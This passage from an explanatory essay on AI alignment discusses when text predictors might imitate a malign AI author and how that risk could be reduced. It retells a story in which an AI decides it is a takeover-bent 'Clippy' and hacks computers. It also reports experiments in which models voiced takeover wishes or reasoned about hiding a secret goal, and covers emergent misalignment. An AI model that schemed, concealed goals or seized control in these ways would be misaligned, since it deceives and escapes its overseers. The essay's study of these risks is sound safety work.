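This weakens the argument, but the danger remains. A real model might give no weight to a hidden malign AI and answer an impossible request with the kind of bluff a human would write, as GPT-3.5 did in the sample headed as a technical report. It might also give the malign AI far more weight than an ideal predictor would, because people have written many stories in which brilliant machines turn out to be villains. The problem would then appear even with requests well above the calculated floor. Users can't work out from an ideal predictor's odds which of these models they have.

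### A model that takes itself for a character

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) imagines the second kind of model. A program called HQU learns to earn rewards in games and web tasks and to predict text. One text it reads is about AIs that seem safe at first but later turn against people to make paperclips, and it includes a dialogue with one called Clippy. The description fits HQU's own circumstances, so the idea "I am Clippy" slightly improves its predictions. HQU gives this idea a probability of perhaps 0.001%.

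HQU then estimates that it would get an enormous reward if Clippy took over the computers that set its reward. It starts to favour what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. It counts those choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1%. When HQU comes across a badly written website, it breaks in. A safe AI would not have done this, so HQU concludes that it is Clippy. This is the same mistake as treating a guessed pile depth as evidence of firm ground, except that here the guess is about who is acting.

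Cohen and Hutter call this the Character Destiny argument and reduce it to three steps. First, a system trained to imitate human text comes to treat its recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Second, it continues that story the way it predicts the story will go. Third, the predicted story ends with the AI taking control of humanity and causing human extinction, so the system takes those actions.

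They think the first step is unlikely unless somebody arranges it. Humans on Earth wrote the training data, which is also the best explanation of it, so nothing in the data would lead a good imitator to favor a story about a superintelligence. The exception is a prompt that opens such a story. They mention ChaosGPT, a program whose makers deliberately gave a language model the role of a destructive AI.

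Cohen and Hutter's other answer applies even then. The imitated author is a human writing fiction, and no human writer knows how to take over the world. The writer can only describe the strategy in outline, for example by saying that the AI seized the power grid. They ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in an online document, with the character's actions connected to the internet. The world would be no less safe as the story grew, because the text that lets a character take over a fictional world is very different from the text that would work in the real one.

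Both answers are strong if the program only imitates human text, but Branwen's program, HQU, also maximises reward, so a tiny probability can matter. If being Clippy would bring a million times the usual reward, a 0.001% chance of it is worth ten times the usual reward, and an agent that maximises expected reward will act on it. A predictor that gives Clippy a 0.001% probability writes as Clippy about once in 100,000 samples. The story is therefore a better warning about systems trained on rewards than about predictors, and Cohen and Hutter's shortened version hides the difference.

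Post-training also weakens their first answer, because an AI does produce a chatbot's words. Marks and colleagues say this is one of the first things a model learns about the Assistant. They expect the model to fill in the rest of the character from the AIs in its pretraining text, many of them fictional. They say assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world to make as many paperclips as possible.

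Marks and colleagues show the same effect in a finished model. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about keeping this hidden, and then gave the user a harmless answer. This shows what the model fills in when a prompt implies that the AI it describes is hiding something. It isn't evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the opening had already said that one existed. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged the paperclip goal, which is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

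They also describe a version of character destiny that requires no scheming by the Assistant. A model might predict a whole story in which the Assistant is a character. The Assistant could be sincerely helpful at first and then become corrupt, like the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, because that is how such stories go. Anyone who checked the Assistant for bad intentions before the change would find none. Cohen and Hutter's second answer still applies, since the villain can do only what the model knows how to do. But their paper is about extinction, and a villain with the skills of a competent human programmer could do a great deal of damage without causing extinction.

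### When bad characters spread

Experiments have shown that a small amount of evidence about a character can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. The models in these experiments selected bad characters from among those they already represented. None of the experiments showed a model predicting a malign superintelligence because a request was too hard for humans.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour produces many other kinds. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues describe the same pattern in models trained on incorrect answers to medical questions. Such answers could come from someone malicious or sarcastic, so training makes both characters more likely.

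The control condition is the most important evidence for author inference. The broad hostility disappeared when the requests openly asked for insecure code. If the flawed code alone had caused the hostility, it should have had much the same effect either way.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the character inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. They found several features that were more active in the misaligned versions of the model, and named the one with the most control over the behaviour the "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues think this suggests that the extra training moved GPT-4o towards a type of character it had already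 learned. But those quotations come from familiar human villains, and a model would have less material to draw on for a superhuman deceiver.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that models trained on narrow bad data became much more misaligned on some test questions than on others. The activations a question produced before the narrow training could partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different training schedules to teach the narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but none worked well. These results fit the view that a model's earlier learning determines which characters it can easily adopt, although a correlation between activations and scores doesn't identify a character.

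If earlier learning matters that much, text about AI in the pretraining data should affect how a model portrays an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories of evil machines, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

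They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or secretly to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model chose the misaligned action, before any post-training:

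| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions that no document had covered. Bad examples added six points where the documents matched the questions and nothing elsewhere. Choosing at random between the two options gives 50%, so even the worst model was close to chance on average and far from imitating a committed schemer.

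The filtering result is the most relevant to a predictor trained on the ordinary web. It suggests that what people already write about AI makes the AI character somewhat worse. But the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Some of this survived post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. Unexpectedly, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining was better aligned after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to find and correct in post-training. When they added the bad examples only near the end of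 pretraining, the harm persisted.

These are small models answering one multiple-choice question at a time. Each was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The post-training was simpler than what leading developers use. The questions measure which action a model picks for an AI character, not whether the model could carry out a deception.

Tice and colleagues found that training models on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect them from emergent misalignment when they were then narrowly trained on unsafe data. A model with a better default character can evidently still shift to a worse one when given new evidence. A prompt that asks for work beyond human ability is also new evidence about the author, and none of these studies tested how such a prompt affects the character the model selects.

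## Ways to keep the imitated author human, and what they cost

The odds that a predictor imitates a malign AI depend on how likely people were to write the requested text and how likely such an AI was to exist and write it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss eight ways of changing those odds or coping with them. They argue for and against each from first principles but test none. Most of these methods also reduce the expert ability that made prediction attractive.

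### Asking for a world without dangerous AI

A user could describe a world in which nobody has built a powerful AI. The simplest way is to give the report a date in the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build one. But people are much less likely to design a two-tonne footbridge by next month than within ten years, so the early date also makes a human author less likely.

To keep the ten years, the user could add news of an event that would slow AI progress. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster at chip factories, a breakdown in supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing or a catastrophic solar flare. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The model must assign the event a fairly high probability, because otherwise it may attribute the news to a malign AI that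 already exists and could have faked it.

Adding a chip-factory disaster to the prompt can make a malign author less likely or more likely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people have a 1 in 100 chance of designing the two-tonne bridge within ten years. The model assigns a probability of one in a million to a malign AI existing today and 1% to one appearing within the ten years, and either would certainly publish a design. The probability that the author is malign is then 50%. A disaster would cut the chance of a malign AI appearing within the ten years from 1% to 1 in 100,000. If the model assigns the disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000, adding it to the prompt lowers the probability of a malign author to about 9%. That probability rises to 99% if the model assigns the disaster only a one in a million chance.

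The user therefore needs to know the probability the model assigns to the disaster, which may differ from their own estimate. Hubinger and colleagues think users could ask the model for its probabilities of future events, but expect this to be harder for an altered version of the present. The conditions described in the prompt also affect the simulated engineers' work. Expensive computers might slow them down a little, whereas a nuclear war could leave them without a steel industry.

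### Training on old text, or only on human text

Developers could train a model only on data from before a chosen year and never use it to predict beyond the present. The minimum risk would then depend on the chance that a malign AI existed in that earlier year, which should be lower. But the model would lack everything people have learned since. Data that ended in 1999 would not cover the Millennium Bridge's sway, and the models that researchers have trained on pre-1931 text are weak in general. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building large, rich datasets from what is available now, so that developers can still train good models on them years later.

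Alternatively, developers could train on all the data and prompt the model with a past that didn't happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. The model keeps its modern knowledge, but its training data also shows that there was no such war. It might treat the prompt as fiction, or as a sign that a superintelligence had tampered with the past.

A less drastic remedy is to keep recent data but remove AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues compare data collection to a camera, and in those terms the model would learn that the camera never picks up an AI's output. The model could then know a great deal about AIs and still never predict one as the author. This fails if some AI text gets through, because the rule that AIs never write the data would then be false.

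Filtering out AI-written pages gets harder as AI text spreads. If a filter catches 99% of them, about one in 10,000 of the remaining pages is AI-written when AIs wrote 1% of the original pages, and about one in 100 when they wrote half. Many pages also aren't clearly human or AI-written, such as a design report that an engineer drafted with a chatbot and then corrected.

Developers now also add AI-written text to their training data on purpose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) notes that laboratories already spend substantial compute generating synthetic data at pretraining scale. It cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute roughly quadruples. Giving up machine-written text would therefore probably reduce a model's abilities far more today than it would have in 2023.

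Hubinger and colleagues also object that a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wants, and that their text would pass even a perfect filter. They call this perhaps the most fatal objection. It applies only if the model predicts that such an AI exists. The filter would still help prevent the model from imitating ordinary chatbots.

### Choosing a safer AI, or checking its answer

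If the model is going to predict an AI author, the user could try to make that AI a well-behaved one. For example, the user could write a prompt in which the major laboratories have all agreed to build AIs by some method thought to be safe, or in which they cooperate and test their systems far more than real laboratories do. This option gives up the least ability, since the predicted author can still be superhuman.

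The user has to know which method to name, though, and someone who knew that could build the AI directly. A prompt that only claims a method succeeded can backfire. If the model gives the method some chance of working, the claim raises that chance. If the model gives it no chance, the claim instead raises the probability of a mistake or a manipulation. Each such claim also makes the whole condition less probable. Hubinger and colleagues see more value in this approach as a backup, in case other attempts to exclude AI authors fail.

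Another option is to ask the model how best to condition it. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment outright, so it is more plausible that a human wrote the answer. The user still needs a reason to trust the answer. The simulated researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists, and by then the developers would have used up their lead over less careful rivals on this plan.

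Another option is to let the author be anyone and accept only answers that a machine can check, such as formal proofs. This works best in mathematics, where a program can verify every step. For the footbridge, software could verify that the stress in a given truss, under given loads, never exceeds the stated strength of its steel. It would miss that a grade of steel turns brittle in frost unless the specification covered frost, and no proof can establish that the river bank is firm.

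Hubinger and colleagues expect little from this remedy, because people can formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. The checking software may also have flaws, and the text could manipulate anyone who reads it. The council could reduce the risk of manipulation by having the checker output only "valid" or "invalid", but then nobody would learn anything from the proof.

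### Splitting the work into parallel parts

A long simulated project gives an AI more time to appear within it. The council could instead simulate several short projects in parallel, using separate model runs for a lighter deck, the foundations and the bearings. Each project starts from today's knowledge and covers perhaps a year. People then combine the results.

The runs have to stay separate, because feeding one run's output into the next multiplies together the small probabilities of people completing each part. Suppose people have a 1 in 100 chance of completing each of four parts, and the model assigns a one in a million chance that a malign AI already exists and could fake all of them. If the runs are chained, the probability of a malign author reaches 99% by the last run. If they are separate, the risk is about 0.01% per run, or 0.04% in total.

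This restriction prevents a lot of useful work. The foundation study needs the weight of the deck to determine the size of the foundations. An ordinary weight is harmless to put in a prompt, but a deck that weighs almost nothing is the kind of unlikely result that the council needed to keep out. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the restriction rules out most schemes in which copies of a model solve a hard problem by passing partial answers to one another. Training the model on the combined answers would be no better, because the model would then be learning from AI-written text.

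Parallel runs also accumulate risk. If each has a probability p of imitating a malign AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.1%, the chance of sampling a malign author at least once is 1% in ten runs, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. A user who samples enough to have a good chance of finding a sound design that appears once in 1,000 runs has the same chance of sampling an equally rare malign author.

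The runs may not be independent. If the model's predictions already reflect whether malign AIs are at work, and only the user is unsure, then either all the runs imitate a malign AI or none do, and the risk stays at 0.1% however many samples the user draws. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that an AI that wanted to influence the results could hide its traces from the internet, which would keep the model uncertain and make its samples less alike.

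Hubinger and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote across similar runs, which could filter out an occasional malign answer. But the user has to be sure that merely producing that answer does no harm. They give the example of a model that predicts an AI trying to hack the computers it runs on.

### Asking for less

The fallback is to accept that conditioning is unsafe for anything beyond what people would produce, and not to ask for more. The other remedies can at best raise the limit from what a typical person would do to the max-human level.

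Even below that level, a request that exceeds the model's own ability makes an AI author more likely without improving the results. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend staying on what they call the capability elicitation frontier, where the request matches the most the model can do. To find it, they would list conditions from likely to unlikely, measure the results down the list, and stop when the results no longer improve.

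For the footbridge, the list might look like this, again with invented numbers and a one-in-a-million prior on a malign AI:

| What the opening describes | Chance that people produce it | Designs that pass an independent check | Probability of a malign author |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary design report | 1 in 10 | 40% | 0.001% |
| A senior engineer's report with full calculations | 1 in 100 | 65% | 0.01% |
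| The winner of an international competition | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1% |
| A bridge half the weight of any yet built | 1 in a million | 80% | 50% |

The results stop improving after the competition-winner opening, so the council would use that one and give up the record-breaking bridge. It might well settle for the senior engineer's report instead, since gaining the last 15 points multiplies the risk by a hundred.

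The procedure has two weaknesses. The council has to sample from the fourth opening to learn that it adds nothing, which exposes the council to the risk it wanted to avoid. The measurement also relies on the independent check, and a malign author would write a design that passes it. The score might then rise because the author has changed, not because the bridges have improved.

Stopping when quality levels off also means stopping at the limit of the model's ability, which may be well past the point where it is safe. If the model could design a half-weight bridge, the pass rate would keep rising into the rows where a malign author is likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to reach a stage where careful conditioning fails and no known method can safely draw out their full ability.

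Asking for less sacrifices almost nothing when designing an ordinary footbridge, because engineers design good ones all the time, but it sacrifices more in alignment research. Hubinger and colleagues say their approach can reduce the danger from AI only if work above the typical human level, but below the human maximum, changes the situation substantially.

### Accepting some of the risk

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* argues that users should sometimes deliberately risk imitating a malign author, because alignment research could also fail in other ways, such as running out of time. Suppose that without simulated research there is a 60% chance of running out of time, and so a 40% chance of success. If simulated research cut the first risk to 50% and added an independent 5% risk of a malign author, the chance of success would rise to 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. Even adding one percentage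 point to one risk to remove one point from the other helps, as long as the risk being reduced is the larger one.

The essay also gives a formula for deciding whether to simulate a plan or carry it out. Let n be the probability that the model gives to a world with no manipulative AI, before any condition, and c the chance that the plan succeeds in such a world. Then:

chance of success by simulating = nc ÷ (nc + 1 − n)

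With n = 0.99, a plan with a 10% chance of success in reality has a 91% chance in simulation, because the user conditions on its success and copies the result. A plan with a 99.9% chance in reality drops to 99.0%. The council is in the second case, since it can hire an engineer. The 91% is optimistic because it assumes that the model can write a real solution and that a mistaken one could never meet the condition.

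Users can reduce the risk by choosing the broadest condition that is good enough. A commenter on the essay proposed choosing at random among several conditions, so that an AI couldn't anticipate which one to fake. The essay's author replied that this seems equivalent to asking for any one of them, which is safer only because it is a weaker request. Choosing a broad condition conflicts with the earlier remedy for prompts that look like parody, which adds signatures and inspection records that each make the condition more specific.

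The whole argument depends on the simulation risk being small. The essay asserts that the risk was small when the essay was written, but that claim becomes harder to defend as AIs grow more capable and write more of the text that models learn from.

### Writing a chosen character into the training data

The remaining two approaches change the model instead of the prompt. Minder and colleagues tried to make the Assistant a well-behaved character from the start of pretraining. They selected about 10% of the training documents, half harmful and half harmless by volume, and had another language model add a short comment to each, preceded by a special marker. In each comment, the character reflects in the first person on the text so far and cites a written list of principles. Post-training on answers written in the same manner then links this character to the Assistant.

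Minder and colleagues tested their larger models, which had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens, on two-choice dilemmas that the comments had never targeted. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. The difference was only about two points for models with 1.7 billion weights and less training.

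Adding the same comments only near the end of pretraining did not improve the larger model's choices in the dilemmas, but it did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The comments mostly did not reduce general ability, though it dropped slightly in the larger models that received them near the end.

The improvement in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the character, and it was partly fragile. After further training on chemistry lessons, models that had complied with about 2% of one set of harmful requests complied with 20% to 60%. But the models with early comments still made better choices than the others, and mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what the models had lost. Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether the character survives reinforcement learning or works at the scale of leading models.

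This remedy is much better tested than any of the prompts, but it doesn't keep the author human. It shapes the AI that the model imitates, as the prompts about safer AIs try to do, and it adds 2.7 billion tokens of machine-written text to the training data. The experiments measured values and refusals, so they provide no evidence that the method could produce a structural engineer's competence. They also didn't include requests for work beyond human ability, and such requests might lead the model to predict an AI other than the Assistant.

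### Estimating truth instead of predicting an author

TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. He wants the core of Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of inferring who would have written it.

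In the design that *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes, software first rewrites the training data to distinguish "the contractor wrote that the bank is firm" from "the bank is firm". Measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts, and nearly everything else counts as somebody's claim. During training, the model has to explain each claim, and one possible explanation must be that the claim is true. For example, a firm bank would explain both the contractor's letter and a good soil test, while a wish to save money would explain only the letter.

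A user can then ask directly whether a bridge built from a given set of drawings would hold a full crowd. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that nobody could condition a model on facts like this, and most of their difficulties follow from that assumption. If the model assigns a significant probability to a malign AI having produced the drawings, its honest estimate of the bridge's safety should fall, whereas a text predictor that assigned the same probability would continue the text as that AI would.

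An estimator doesn't produce designs, so LawZero describes pairing a generator that proposes ideas with a neutral estimator that checks them. Pairing the two brings back the problem of searching for a high score. If the estimator approves one in every million unsound bridge designs, a generator that tries ten million of them will get about ten approved.

Before releasing an answer, a separate program uses the estimator to predict how much the release would raise the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of a harm that people have specified, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. For example, if publishing a design raises the odds of a fatal collapse from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by 2.3, and a program with a threshold of 1 would withhold the design.

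Training must never reward the estimator for the effects of its answers. The designers also give it no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, had argued that a system needs some persistent state to keep track of a goal.

Bengio's team proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous estimator:

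P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The team groups all possible estimators by their training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous estimator would be at most one in a million. The team argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C is small because training gives no reward for consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish a value for R or C.

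The proof is meant for harms that need sustained deception, such as an AI's bid for power. The guarantee doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, such as an error about a steel grade, which can make a footbridge fall. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, prompts designed to fool the system, or agents that people build around it. The team has listed requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but has no finished algorithm for it. They also have to assume that explaining claims by facts will work better for the model than imitating the people who made them.

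LawZero has published this theory and experiments on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because he now expects serious trouble sooner. It aims to show how to train AIs without almost systematically teaching them to cheat for rewards and hide it.

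## How much of today's expert-level performance comes from imitation

Ensuring that a model imitates a human author only helps if the systems people rely on are imitators. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that most of a language model's ability comes from pretraining, and that later training mainly directs this ability toward particular tasks. If they were right, a predictor with a good prompt could do nearly everything a reinforcement-trained model can, and developers would lose little capability by choosing the predictor.

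If this bet is right, a base model given enough attempts should solve the problems its reinforcement-trained version solves, and better prompts or better sampling should recover most of the performance gained from that training. A problem that the trained model solves reliably but the base model fails in thousands of attempts would count against the bet.

### Counting attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem:

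pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model calculates the load on a footbridge correctly in 20% of attempts and its sideways sway in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the load to 90% but lowers the rate on the sway to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k is:

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

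The training has quadrupled the score on a single attempt and put one of the two problems out of reach.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights to versions trained on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

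A model can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of attempts. It wrote at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The team also found that a trained model's answers were already likely outputs of its base model, although they checked this on only two problems.

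During one training run, the first-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base models in these tests received no sample solutions, so they had less help than conditioning on an expert would give. But the programming tests started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare pure predictors with models trained further.

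Distillation, in which a model learns to predict a stronger model's worked answers, extended the range of problems the model could solve. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is also imitation, but it imitates another AI, which in this case had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training runs mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required format. When the researchers continued a run for 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning a little.

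Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards carry no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies it to copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points before post-training. The earliest copies improved little even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards, and the latest also improved a great deal with random ones. Random rewards don't depend on which answers are right, so those copies must have improved by drawing on abilities they already had.

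A high pass@256 is of little use to a council that can't tell which of the 256 designs are sound. Reinforcement learning makes the correct answer likely on the first attempt, which is very useful even if the training adds no new ability.

### Recovering the ability without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get that benefit from the base model's own probabilities. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one. Low-temperature sampling can apply the same power one token at a time, but the result is different.

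The earlier choice between many arch designs and one common truss design shows the difference. Suppose there are 60 arch designs with a 1% chance each, and the truss design has a 40% chance. Sampling one token at a time favours "arch", because the arch designs together have a 60% chance. Raising the probability of each whole design to the fourth power instead gives the truss a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and the arches a combined weight of 60 × 0.01⁴, or 0.0000006. The program then almost always writes the truss design.

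Computing these probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du's program approximates them by writing a block of text, choosing a random point in the answer so far, and rewriting everything after that point. It keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It attempts ten such rewrites per block.

They tested the method on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and the GPQA Diamond science questions. These are the percentage scores for a base model with 7 billion weights that specialises in mathematics:

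| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling achieved 87% of it. Power sampling outperformed reinforcement learning on programming, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems, so this doesn't show what training on programming would have achieved.

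The method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. The ratio grows with length, so by the same formula a 30,000-token design report would take about 390 times as many. Like low-temperature sampling, the method also reinforces mistakes that most engineers share. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) refines the method and compares several rival versions, again on these three short benchmarks and with small models.

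Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the ability to reason inside the network. They sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds by what each sentence does, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that brings out that behaviour.

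The base model then wrote answers while the trained model ran alongside it. Where their next-token predictions differed, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add to the base model's activations. For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid closed an average of about 76% of the gap between base and trained scores while altering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Adding random directions instead made the base model worse. For four distilled models, the hybrid closed 11% of the gap.

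Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. But the hybrid needs the trained model to decide when to intervene, so it is not a base model working alone. It also did worse than its average on harder work. For the two larger reinforcement-trained models, it recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on competition mathematics.

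### When training adds something new

The most common training method in these studies is GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore cannot directly teach the problems that are furthest beyond the base model's ability.

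Reinforcement learning can teach a model a new action if the model makes enough attempts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial world, the outcome depends on how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success with the new action. The model discovers the action and uses it widely if that number is above a threshold; otherwise, training only strengthens existing habits. If an action succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each group has 16 attempts, about one group in 625 contains a success. A run of 1,000 groups would then probably contain one or two successful groups, and a run of 100,000 would contain about 160. Two research teams could therefore train the same base model and reach opposite conclusions about whether it can learn the action because one trained for longer.

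In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial task in which they could check every step. A model learned rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens. Many were too long to reduce one rule at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

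The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 new problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. During that training, it first got better at using the original rules, then combined them into valid shortcuts that it reused on other problems.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first and then stopped improving. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. The imitating copy learns the shortcut from those two successes. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the shortcut less likely because the shortcut appears in 75% of failures but only 50% of successes.

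The team reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find compact solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a related model solved none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after training in stages. This experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but it doesn't compare the trained model with a pure predictor, because the starting model had already gone through post-training.

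Evidence from less artificial tasks supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. Base models sometimes need hundreds of attempts to match trained ones, so 32 may be too few to rule out the base models catching up. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after training, agents that search for information did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16, and solved some problems the starting model had failed in all 16.

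*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. The paper describes a "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve more problems, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, in which it solves those problems more reliably. It says the discovery phase unlocks "dormant pathways", which is consistent with pretraining having already supplied the parts of these abilities. The model learned from fewer examples and reached higher scores than one with 104 billion weights, so better pretraining also made the reinforcement learning more productive.

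Cai and colleagues found another way past the limit. They identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of them. This small amount of imitation let the model learn from more problems by trial and error during the reinforcement learning that followed. After three rounds of this process, average pass@256 had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

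The evidence supports the 2023 bet for short mathematics problems and brief training runs. The rewriting task is a clear counterexample to the stricter claim that later training can never add an ability, although even there pretraining supplied the rules from which the model built its shortcuts. Nobody has measured how much pretraining and later training each contribute to performance on a design project, where a program can't grade the final answer and the hardest part may be deciding what to calculate.

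### What the strongest systems of 2026 do

The strongest current systems are post-trained models that run in a loop with tools such as a web browser or command line. Their scores reflect what they learned from human text, what they learned from rewards, and what the tools contribute.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, reports a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust. A 50% success rate is also far lower than a council would want from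 a bridge designer.

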